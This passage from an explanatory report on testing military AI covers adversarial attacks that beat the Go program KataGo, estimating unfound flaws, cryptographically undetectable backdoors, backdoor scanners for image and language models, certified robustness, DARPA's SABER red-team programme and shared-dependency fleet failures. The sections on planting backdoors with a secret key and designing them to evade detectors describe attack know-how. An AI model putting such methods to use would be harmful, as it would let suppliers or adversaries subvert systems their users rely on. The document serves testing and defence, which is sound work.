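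The second defence consisted of nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently, to check whether the old design had caused the weakness.

| Defence | Against the earlier attack | Against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
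| Rule against early passing | Won all 1,000 games | Lost 95.7% at 4,096 steps |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Never lost to the original ring attack | Lost 65% at 4,096 steps to a ring attack; lost 91% at 512 steps to the two-stone trick |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Won more than 95% | Lost 42% at 65,536 steps |
| Different network design | Lost 2.5% at 512 steps | Lost 78% at 65,536 steps |

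A brigade that tested only against known attacks would see the results in the middle column, while an enemy would see those in the last. Finding the new attacks took fairly little computing. The adversary that won 42 percent of games against the nine-round defence used 26 percent as much computing as the defence, and the one that found the two-stone trick used 6 percent as much as its victim. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seemed to learn each one separately.

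Newer experiments on other systems, though small, suggest the same thing. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that were closely matched in ordinary play finished 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. Tseng and colleagues had suggested training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried two such methods, called League and PSRO, in a fighting game. Both made the agents harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still beat each of them more than half the time. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had AI coding agents attack and defend a simulated car and a simulated walking robot for eight rounds. Some defences held and others kept failing, and in the fifth and sixth rounds of the walking experiment the attackers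 began to target the new defence. Each robot had only one run, so the results are mainly illustrative.

Go differs from the brigade's problem in one way that makes attacks easier and another that makes them harder. The attackers could play unlimited games against the exact program they wanted to beat, whereas the neighbour has a drone that is 12 versions old. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, while a drone's camera has to cope with anything the enemy can paint, build or park in front of it.

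The adversary that used the ring attack had trained only against KataGo, and it won just 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. A Go expert on the team then studied its games, learned the attack, and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. An enemy that understands why its pattern works may likewise be able to adapt it to a version of the recogniser it has never seen.

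### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

If a red team finds 20 flaws in the drone, the staff will want to know how many it missed. They can get a rough answer by hiring a second team that works separately. Suppose the second team finds 15 flaws, 6 of which the first team also found. The second team has then found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 percent. If it found 30 percent of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of 50:

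N ≈ 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The teams together know of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain unfound. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is loose because the overlap is only six, and a standard 95 percent interval for the total runs from the 29 known flaws to nearly 70.

A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes every flaw is equally easy for the second team to find, whether or not the first team found it. Two teams with the same training and software will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the drone has 100 flaws, but the usual tools can find only 40 of them. If each team finds a random selection of those 40, both will find about 7 or 8 of the same flaws, and they will estimate a total of about 40. The other 60 don't affect the estimate, however many times the teams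 repeat it. An enemy with its own tanks, paints and radar engineers may be searching among those 60.

The formula can also greatly overestimate the total if one team studies only the camera and the other only the radio, because they will find almost no flaws in common. It's also somewhat unclear what counts as one flaw, since one weakness in a trained model can yield any number of patterns. The teams need to agree beforehand to count patterns as one flaw if the same repair stops them all.

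The staff can test the estimate by bringing in a third team that works as differently as possible from the first two, perhaps from an allied army that uses other tools. If there are 50 flaws and 29 are known, about 58 percent of the flaws the third team finds should already be known. If it finds ten and only two were known, the first two teams probably searched in similar ways, and the staff should discard the estimate of 50.

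### Backdoors that testing provably misses

Red teams may find an ordinary flaw by searching longer. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that red teams cannot expect to find some backdoors this way. In their scenario, a dishonest supplier trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key. The key lets the supplier change the model's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly.

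The first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in the fine detail of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. A tester would have to forge a signature to discover the backdoor by trying inputs. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable in this way assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a feasible time, as does most of computer security. The construction works for any model, but the proof covers only testers who feed in inputs and look at the answers. A tester who can inspect the inside of the model might notice the component that checks signatures.

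The second construction is undetectable even to a tester who has the whole model and all its training data, but it covers far fewer models. The main case is random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of randomly chosen waves and trains only the simple step that follows. The dishonest supplier follows the training procedure and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. Telling these numbers from honestly drawn ones would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar result for a simple network with one random layer, based on the difficulty of another problem, sparse principal component analysis.

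The drone's recogniser has many layers, and its manufacturer trained all of them, so the second proof does not apply to it. The first does, but only to trials that examine just the recogniser's inputs and outputs, as most flight trials do. An enemy would also have trouble using a signature in the field, because the camera would have to record exact pixel values from a moving tank in changing light, and those are hard to produce with paint. A backdoor with a cruder trigger, such as a red star, is easier to use, but testers have a better chance of finding it.

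The theorem still means that no amount of testing inputs can prove a model has no backdoor. Some of the protection has to come before testing, from knowing who trained the base model, on what data, and who drew the random numbers. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can work when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical rules, but nobody has shown that recognising tanks follows such rules.

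### What detectors and formal guarantees certify

Practical detectors look for the kinds of backdoor that attackers tend to plant. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, computes the smallest pattern that would make an image model give each possible answer when added to any picture. If a very small pattern makes the model label every picture a farm lorry, while every other answer needs a large pattern, the model may have a backdoor. For language models, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that gets a model to leak parts of the data used to poison it and reconstructs likely triggers from them. The scanner needs access to the model's internal numbers.

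A detector's success rate applies to the kinds of backdoor it was tested on. Suppose the staff think there is a 2 percent chance that the base model has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95 percent of backdoors with 5 percent false alarms. If it raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if the enemy designed its backdoor to evade this detector, so that the detector would catch it only 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1.7 percent. The staff cannot tell which of the two cases they are in.

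Formal guarantees, by contrast, cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) ran a classifier on many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and took the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, they can calculate a limit below which no change to the picture can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

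On ImageNet, a large standard collection of pictures, they could guarantee a correct answer for 49 percent of pictures against any change smaller than 0.5. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. This is a strong mathematical result, but it covers only tiny changes. Altering one colour value in one pixel by 0.5 already reaches the limit. At 500 metres, a tank's hull covers about 23 by 8 pixels in the invented drone's camera, or 552 colour values. Paint that changed each value by 0.3 would produce a total change of about 7, or 14 times the limit.

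Other guarantees deal with patches. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks different parts of a picture and compares the resulting answers. It uses enough mask positions that at least one mask must cover any patch up to a given size. It guarantees the right answer for 62 percent of ImageNet pictures against one square patch that covers 2 percent of the picture. The method is better suited to a sticker beside an object than to paint on the object, because a mask large enough to hide all of a tank's paint would also hide the tank.

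Either kind of guarantee is worth having, because no enemy attack within its limit can break it, however clever. The staff should ask how many metres of paint the limit covers at a given distance, and for what share of pictures the guarantee holds.

### What a test range leaves out

A signal strong enough to jam a drone's satellite navigation can also reach airliners and mobile phones, so testers need permission to transmit it. That permission often covers only certain hours, frequencies and power levels. The brigade may therefore have tested its drones against only a few hours of weak jamming, while the enemy's jammers will run at full power all day.

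An enemy can also watch the tests, and a force that hides its best countermeasures by not using them there is testing a different system from the one it will take to war. Engineers also cannot reproduce the enemy's wartime reserve modes on the range, because they can copy only signals that somebody has recorded.

The drone also changes, because its manufacturer issues a new version every two months. If the brigade spreads its 3,000 trials over a year, each of the six versions gets 500, and the bound for any one version is 0.6 percent instead of 0.1. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends repeating parts of the testing when a weapon moves to a new environment, and deciding at what point changes have made it a new weapon. By that standard, the manufacturer needs a test it can finish in days.

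### SABER and the state of American testing

The United States spends more on military AI than any other country, but its military research agency, DARPA, says in *SABER*, a public programme page, that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. The results may therefore overstate or understate what an enemy could do in the field.

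SABER's purpose is to build a red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on the model, cyberattacks and jamming. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who runs it, told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that the Pentagon was starting without a test ground for this kind of red team, adequate tools or proper guidelines for certifying one. He also told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data and links around it.

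DARPA plans two nine-month exercises within a 24-month programme. In the first, the red team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. In the second, it will try to make a small drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise will include experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. It will also have to deal with more than one sensor at a time and will try poisoning the data.

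Bastian's measure of the red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour manages 8 under attack, so that P is 0.4, and that T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the team then cuts the vehicle's speed to 4 kilometres an hour for the same time and money, R rises to 3.0, a 20 percent gain. DARPA's goals are a 20 percent gain by the third experiment and 40 percent for the fourth. If the team meets these goals against an unchanged vehicle, the first month's result will have made the vehicle look safer than it was, and a one-week red-team test could mislead a force in the same way.

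No results from SABER appear to be public yet. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and evaluation tools for the programme, but it reported no findings. The public may never see many results, because the exercises require a secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. The programme's scope also excludes improving the systems under attack, although the red team will report its findings to their developers.

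American testers cannot yet do all the testing that American rules require. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires testing to show that a system works as intended against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but three months later Bastian was still describing the lack of guidelines for red teams.

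The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees such testing, is one of SABER's partners. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous strength. He said a review had found work that was redundant or not required by law. The army, navy and air force run most operational tests themselves, so the order did not stop the testing, but it left fewer independent people to question the results as the systems were becoming harder to test.

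### What testing does achieve

Red teams are still worth the money because they remove the exploits that are easiest to find first. In the Go experiments, the passing trick took about 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, and a simple rule stopped it completely. The ring attack took about 2,200 days. After the developers trained KataGo against it, the attackers spent another 1,155 days and won less than half their games. One new attack on the program that had been through nine rounds of defence stopped improving after about 1,400 days, when it was winning only 4 percent of games at 4,096 steps. Determined attackers eventually succeeded, but a neighbouring state with a small laboratory might have given up.

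Repairing a known weakness also took much less computing than finding it. In the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. A defender who finds a flaw first can therefore repair it with modest computing and make an enemy's secret exploit useless, even without knowing that the enemy had it.

Tests can also measure how quickly the brigade recovers, even if it has not guessed the enemy's pattern. The red team can paint a few target vehicles with a pattern of its own without telling anyone. The staff then record how many drones the operators launch before they notice the problem, how long they take to stop, and how many days it takes to load retrained software on every drone. The times would vary somewhat with the pattern, but most of the delay probably comes from noticing the problem, making decisions and loading software, which would take about as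 long in a war.

### Wording for a test report

A commander who reads only one page of a long report will base plans on that page. Its author should state which version was tested, under what conditions, what access the attackers had and how long they had, and should leave out any conclusion about attacks that nobody tried. The examples below use the fictional drone's results.

| The report may state | The report may not state |
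|---|---|
| "Version 14 missed no tanks in 3,000 independent daylight trials in the open. For unpainted tanks in those conditions, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1 percent." | "The drone will miss fewer than 0.1 percent of enemy tanks in daylight." |
| "Two teams with full access found 29 flaws in six weeks. After repairs, they could not reproduce 26 of them." | "Three flaws remain." |
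| "The detector raised no alarm. It catches 95 percent of the types of backdoor listed in the annex." | "The model contains no backdoor." |
| "For 49 percent of test pictures, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the correct answer. Paint on a tank exceeds this limit." | "The recogniser is certified against adversarial inputs." |
| "When the red team used a pattern unknown to the operators, they stopped launching after 40 minutes and had a retrained version on every drone after five days." | "The brigade can recover from any attack within five days." |

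The report also needs an expiry date, because version 14 will be out of date in about two months. After that, unless the brigade repeats the trials, nobody will have tested the version running on the drones.

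## Estimating how much of a fleet would fail together

If each drone has a 5 percent chance of failing on a given day, a fleet of 500 might have about 25 failures every day, or none on most days and 500 on one day in 20. Testing drones one at a time can't show how many would fail together, which depends on what the drones have in common.

In a common-cause failure, many units fail at once because they share a weakness. Drones can share model weights (the numbers inside a trained model), training data, a type of sensor, an update server, a satellite link, a navigation source or a supplier.

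### Drawing a dependency table

Suppose the brigade replaces its 600 identical drones with a mixed fleet of 500. (All figures for this fleet are invented.) The new fleet has 300 of type A, the attack drone described so far, and 150 of type B, a longer-range attack drone from a second manufacturer. The other 50 are type C, a manually piloted scout drone with no recogniser.

The staff make a table with a column for each type of drone and a row for each thing the drones depend on. In each cell they write the exact version or supplier, then they count the drones that have the same entry in a row.

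| What the drones may share | Type A (300) | Type B (150) | Type C (50) | Most that could fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Recogniser A, version 14 | Recogniser B, version 3 | None | 300 |
| Base model and its training data | Base model X | Base model X | None | 450 |
| Sensor | Daylight camera P | Daylight camera P | Thermal camera Q | 450 |
| Update server | First manufacturer | Second manufacturer | Second manufacturer | 300 |
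| Satellite link | None, uses radio | Network N | Network N | 200 |
| Navigation source | GPS | GPS | GPS | 500 |
| Supplier of motor controllers | Firm S | Firm T | Firm S | 350 |

Both manufacturers downloaded the same base model, so 450 drones may share its blind spots even though the fleet looks varied. The number that one pattern would fool depends on how well the pattern transfers between the two recognisers.

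The last column gives upper limits. All 500 drones use GPS, for example, but a type C pilot who loses it can still follow a road by eye. The staff should note beside each row what each type can do without the shared item. If a manufacturer won't say which base model it used, the staff should count its drones as sharing one until it does.

Some dependencies appear only when many units operate at once, so testing one drone at a time would miss them. LatestLY's *Starlink Outage Across Globe Disrupts US Navy Drone Tests* describes trials off California in April 2025 in which the satellite network had trouble maintaining connections under what a Navy safety report called "multiple-vehicle load".

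### An average of 68 that almost never happens

If each of the 500 drones fails independently with a probability of 5 percent, the average number of failures is 500 × 0.05 = 25. The standard deviation is

√(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.9

so on about 19 days out of 20, between 15 and 35 drones fail.

Now add a 10 percent chance that the enemy opens the war with an exploit that disables 90 percent of the fleet, the 450 drones built on base model X. The staff might get this 10 percent from a 40 percent chance that the enemy found such an exploit, a 50 percent chance that it still works, and a 50 percent chance that the enemy manages to use it on that scale. If it does, 450 drones fail, plus 5 percent of the other 50. The average number of failures becomes

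0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 452.5 ≈ 68

But the brigade will see roughly 25 failures without the exploit or roughly 450 with it. It will almost never see 68, which would be nearly nine standard deviations above the average without the exploit.

A cruder fleet, in which each drone fails independently 13.55 percent of the time, has the same average of 68 failures. It nearly always has between 415 and 450 drones working. If the battle needs 300, the cruder fleet has enough every time, whereas the other fleet has about 475 nine times out of ten and about 48 the tenth time. The average doesn't show this difference, and the riskier fleet would look better in peacetime records.

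A reserve sized on past failures has the same problem. Suppose the brigade has never had more than 34 failures in any of its 20 exercises, and buys 40 spare drones in the same mix, 36 of which use base model X. If the enemy uses its exploit, the brigade has about 51 working drones, compared with 48 without the spares. To have 475 working drones by buying more of the same mix, it would need a fleet of 5,000.

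The brigade can't learn from its exercise records about an exploit that the enemy is saving for war. Even if the exploit had a 10 percent chance of appearing in each exercise, there would be about a 12 percent chance that it appeared in none of the 20.

The staff should therefore give the commander both outcomes, with a probability for each. The probability of the bad outcome is less reliable than the estimate of its size. Raising that probability from 2 percent to 30 percent would raise the average from about 34 failures to about 153, but the bad outcome would still be about 450 failures. The estimate of 450 comes largely from the dependency table, which the staff can check with the manufacturers.

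### Documented simultaneous failures

The cases below show how units behave when they share a dependency, though none was an exploit held in reserve. Some were accidents, and others were decisions by a supplier or a government.

In February 2007, the US Air Force sent its new F-22 fighters overseas for the first time, from Hawaii to Okinawa. About a third of the way there, satellite navigation and communications began to fail. Time attributes this to software that had no instructions for crossing the International Date Line. The pilots had to follow their tankers back to Hawaii. FlightGlobal reported that 12 aircraft turned back and that the Air Force would not discuss the date-line explanation. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) says six turned back and that the Air Force was correcting roughly 87 aircraft. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007) reports that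 ten F-22s reached Okinawa about a week after the failure. Dozens of aircraft apparently had the flaw, but it appeared only in the few that crossed the date line.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protection software. The file made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* says that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March and withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

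By the time CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file, it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, including some at airlines and hospitals. That was under 1 percent of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* (2024). Six days later, 97 percent of the company's Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives about 99 percent after ten days. Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the file because computers had to start before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand.

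Starlink has failed military users several times. On 24 July 2025, the software that runs its core network failed, and service went down worldwide for about two and a half hours, according to *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025). Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by that April, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Kohanets quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that combat missions continued without live video. In August 2025, another global outage during a US Navy test left operators unable to reach 24 unmanned vessels for almost an hour, according to Jalopnik's *Global Starlink Outage Tanked U.S. Navy Drone Boat Test* (2026).

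In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine cut off Starlink terminals that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Russian troops were using illegally. Babel explains that only terminals on a list of verified devices would still work. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister claimed that Russian command had broken down and that assaults had stopped in many areas. Russian military correspondents also reported disruption, but their reports don't confirm how extensive it was.

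Ukraine then had the same problem. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink, began dropping connections to fast-moving Ukrainian drones. The usual speed limit was about 160 kilometres an hour, but Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that some units lost the link at 72. *Ukrainian military lost millions of dollars' worth of drones*, relaying the New York Times, describes a unit that had dozens of attack drones in flight when their links failed. Many fell, and the unit lost more than $1 million worth of weapons and suspended operations for three more days.

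The cap also affected interceptor drones that protect Ukrainian cities, because they used the same link. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) relays President Zelensky's claim that Russian jet-powered drones were hitting electrical substations as a result. A dependency table that covers only one brigade would miss a connection like this. The cap barely affected stationary terminals and short-range drones flown by radio, according to *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (TechRadar, 2026).

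Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that Starlink was back to full speed, ABC News reports in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). But Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* says units met the speed cap again over Russian-occupied areas from 10 November, and it was still in place there in late November. Drone operators tried other links, but UA.News' *Starshield's speed restrictions are hampering the operations of Ukrainian drones* says they often had to send drones back to the manufacturer to be adapted.

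Reports disagree about who ordered the October cap. According to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026), Reuters traced the order to the White House, while the Wall Street Journal traced it to Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Trump and Musk both deny responsibility. If someone did order it, that person could choose when Ukraine's drones lost their links, much as the owner of an exploit could. That would make the cap a closer parallel to the brigade's problem than an accidental outage is.

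| Case | Shared cause | Number affected | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22s, February 2007 | Navigation software | 6 or 12 aircraft in flight; roughly 87 needed correcting | About a week to reach Okinawa |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | About 8.5 million computers | 97% online after six days, about 99% after ten |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Failure in the core network | Users worldwide, including Ukrainian forces | About 2.5 hours |
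| Starlink, August 2025 | Global network outage | 24 US Navy vessels in one test | Almost an hour |
| Russian forces' Starlink, February 2026 | Deliberate cut-off of unregistered terminals | Unclear | Unclear |
| Starshield, from October 2026 | Speed cap on the satellite link | Dozens of drones in one unit; total unclear | About ten days; cap back from 10 November and still in place late that month |

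Recovery time seems to depend a lot on where the fault is. When Starlink's central software failed, SpaceX restored everyone's service within hours. With the F-22s and the Windows computers, the fault was in each machine, and recovery took days. Drones with a faulty recogniser are more like the F-22s, because somebody has to load new software onto each one.

### Why an exploit might disable fewer drones

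The example with 450 failures assumes that the exploit works on every drone built on base model X. A painted pattern would probably fool fewer of them. Some drones may run a software version that the pattern doesn't work on, or carry another sensor. Others may encounter the tanks in shade, behind trees or from an angle that hides the paint.

The enemy also has to put the pattern in view of each drone, so it must paint every vehicle it wants to protect. If it paints 200 of its 300 tanks, the drones can still recognise the other 100. Painting every tank weeks in advance would give the defender more time to photograph the pattern.

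Suppose that the pattern works on the software versions in 80 percent of the 450 drones, that 70 percent of those fly at painted tanks, and that 75 percent of those see the paint clearly enough for it to work. The pattern then defeats

450 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 189 drones

But the enemy chooses when and where to attack, and can raise several of these figures at once. If it crosses open fields at midday with the pattern painted on nearly every tank, and each share rises to 95 percent, the pattern defeats about 386.

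Drones also meet the enemy at different times. If the brigade launches the 450 evenly over six hours and its operators notice the problem after 40 minutes, they will have launched only 50. The other 400 are still intact, but the brigade can't count on them until it has a fix. The staff should therefore estimate the number of drones wasted separately from the number out of action.

An attack through a shared update or link doesn't depend on terrain, light or paint. It can reach every connected unit within minutes or hours, as the attack on Viasat's modems did. A drone that is switched off or still has the old software may escape at first. Loading an update onto a few drones at a time protects well against a file that causes immediate crashes, as CrowdStrike's did, but much less against a tampered file that works normally until a chosen date, because the whole fleet may have it by then.

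The staff can replace the upper limits in the dependency table with ranges where they have grounds to. For a painted pattern, the base-model row might become 189 to 386. The update row should stay at 300, and the satellite row at 200 unless some of those drones have another link. Buying varied designs can reduce these numbers. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, for example, reported that Linux and macOS computers were unaffected by its faulty update. But different models may still share training data and make the same errors.

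## Deciding how much to rely on autonomy in the opening battle

The brigade's staff can now describe two possible first days of a war to their commander, one on which about 25 drones fail and one on which hundreds do. The commander still has to decide how much of the battle should depend on the drones, and must do so years before any war because the decision determines how many guns and crews the brigade keeps.

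### A payoff table with invented numbers

Suppose the commander has three options. With heavy reliance, drones do nearly all the work of stopping tanks. With mixed reliance, drones share that work with anti-tank guns and crewed vehicles. With no reliance, the brigade uses crewed forces alone. The scores are invented and show how well the opening battle goes for the brigade.

| Reliance on autonomy | The systems work | The enemy exploits them |
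|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 | 10 |
| Mixed | 80 | 50 |
| Crewed forces alone | 60 | 60 |

If q is the chance that the enemy successfully exploits the systems, the average scores are

Heavy: 100 − 90q

Mixed: 80 − 30q

Crewed: 60

Heavy and mixed reliance score the same when 60q = 20, or q = 1/3. Mixed reliance and crewed forces score the same when 30q = 20, or q = 2/3. Heavy reliance is therefore best when q is below 1/3, mixed reliance when q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and crewed forces when q is above 2/3.

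At a q of 30 percent, heavy reliance still comes out slightly ahead on average, 73 to 71. Many commanders would reject that result, and they would have a point, because a country fights its opening battle only once and can't count on good outcomes to make up for a bad one.

### Using the thresholds when nobody can measure q

The staff can't measure q, but they only need to know whether it is above or below each threshold. They should ask which of those answers they could defend to a sceptical reviewer.

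The claim that q is below one third is harder to defend than it looks. The staff's earlier estimate of 10 percent assumed, among other things, a 40 percent chance that the enemy had found an exploit and a 50 percent chance that it still worked. If those figures were 80 and 90 percent, which the evidence doesn't rule out, and the other assumptions stayed the same, q would be 36 percent. The estimate also covers only one exploit. If the enemy had an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding with each of the four classes on the staff's list, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

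An estimate above two thirds would need positive evidence, such as a red team that beats every new version with only the enemy's level of access, or intelligence that the enemy has a current drone and a working pattern. The brigade has neither. Its staff can't defend a very high or very low estimate, so they should consider how much harm each choice would do if they were wrong.

| True value of q | Heavy | Mixed | Crewed |
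|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 77 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53 | 60 |

If the staff choose mixed reliance and q is really 0.1, they give up 14 points, but if they choose heavy reliance and q is 0.9, they give up 41. Mixed reliance is the reasonable default because the most they could lose by choosing it wrongly is less than with any other option. They should also write down what would change their minds, such as a drone lost across the border or a new base model that the enemy can't download.

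### Why q rises with reliance

So far, the table uses the same q for both of the commander's choices. But an exploit takes 90 points from a brigade that relies heavily on its drones and only 30 from a mixed one. The enemy therefore has more reason to look for an exploit against the first brigade and to save it for war.

Suppose q is 25 percent under mixed reliance but 45 percent under heavy reliance. Mixed reliance then scores 72.5. Heavy reliance scores 59.5, slightly worse than crewed forces alone. If the staff had used 25 percent for both, they would have given heavy reliance 77.5 and chosen it. They should estimate q separately for each option, and again whenever the brigade buys more drones or retires more guns.

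### The case for keeping decisive tasks off trained models

People who disagree about how much to rely on autonomy often disagree about particular scores in the payoff table. The most cautious think 10 is far too high for a heavily reliant force that the enemy has exploited. If losing the opening battle means losing the capital, the score might be −100. Heavy reliance would then be best only if q is below about 12 percent, and hardly anyone could defend an estimate that low.

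The technical reason for this view is that fixing one weakness in a trained model can leave others open, as the Go experiments showed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same argument in a study of machine learning in cyber defence. In a policy brief on AI in military decisions, CSET advises armed forces to use AI for narrow questions, leave people to judge matters such as an adversary's intent, and consider ruling AI out of some areas.

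Scharre takes a similar view of decisions that could widen a war. He told 80,000 Hours that autonomous weapons may be fine for some battlefield uses, but adding autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make it more brittle. A machine may lack a soldier's ability to act sensibly on a vague self-defense order without starting a war.

Anthropic acted on a related view in early 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company and that an appeals court upheld the decision. The dispute concerned general-purpose models rather than small recognisers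 like the brigade's.

### The case that going without autonomy costs more

Supporters of rapid adoption dispute the score of 60 for crewed forces. If the enemy sends more drones than gunners can track and jams every radio link, crewed forces might score only 30. The score for a mixed force that has lost its drones might also fall, from 50 to 30. Heavy reliance would then be the best choice for q up to one half, and crewed forces alone would never be better than mixed reliance.

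Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if competitors field machines that decide faster but badly, a question Scharre often quotes. Hegseth is the most prominent current supporter of rapid adoption. On 30 September 2026 he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The planning effort is named after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415, although Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France won the Hundred Years' War.

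People can fail as badly as models, which also favours this side. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with experts, who ranked humans as the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power, because people fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise. Israeli aircrews in 1973 used no AI and were still surprised, so a crewed force shouldn't really get the same score in both columns.

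This argument's main weakness is that it can justify almost any speed of adoption. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two opposing risks: adopting a useful technology too slowly and betting on one that isn't ready. Germany made the second mistake in the Second World War when it moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. The paper also warns that fear of falling behind can lead states to cut testing short, and that this pressure is strongest just before and during wars.

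### The case for accepting early losses and adapting

Others think an exploited force will soon recover from a score of 10. If it can retrain its models, change its tactics and replace its losses within days, heavy reliance might score 50 after an exploit and mixed reliance 60. Heavy reliance would then be the best choice for any q below two thirds.

Finkel's argument for preparing to recover from surprise, rather than trying to predict it, supports this view. So does the approach of Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the planning for the new American command. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which they write that the goal "is not a particular drone" but "a system built to adapt at scale". Vincent reports that the command's approved mission is partly to "operationalize adaptation".

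Adaptation did work for Israel over the Suez front in 1973 and for Ukraine's air defences in 2022, but most of each force had survived the first days, unlike Syria's missile batteries in 1982. West and Strasiser also want competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. That would help weed out systems that break down or handle badly, but an exploit the enemy is saving won't affect any result before the war.

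### Sorting tasks by whether failure can be reversed

These arguments are easier to settle one task at a time. For each task, the staff can ask whether anyone could undo the effects of a failure, and whether there would be enough time to do it. The judgements in the table are rough, and a force with different geography might reach different ones.

| Task | Can the force undo a failure? | Time left to recover | Reliance it can bear |
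|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Rarely, after a missed attack or a response to a false alarm | Minutes | Low for the final judgement; AI can add to other sensors |
| Air defence | No, for whatever the missiles hit | Seconds to minutes | High during an attack, but never on one model or sensor |
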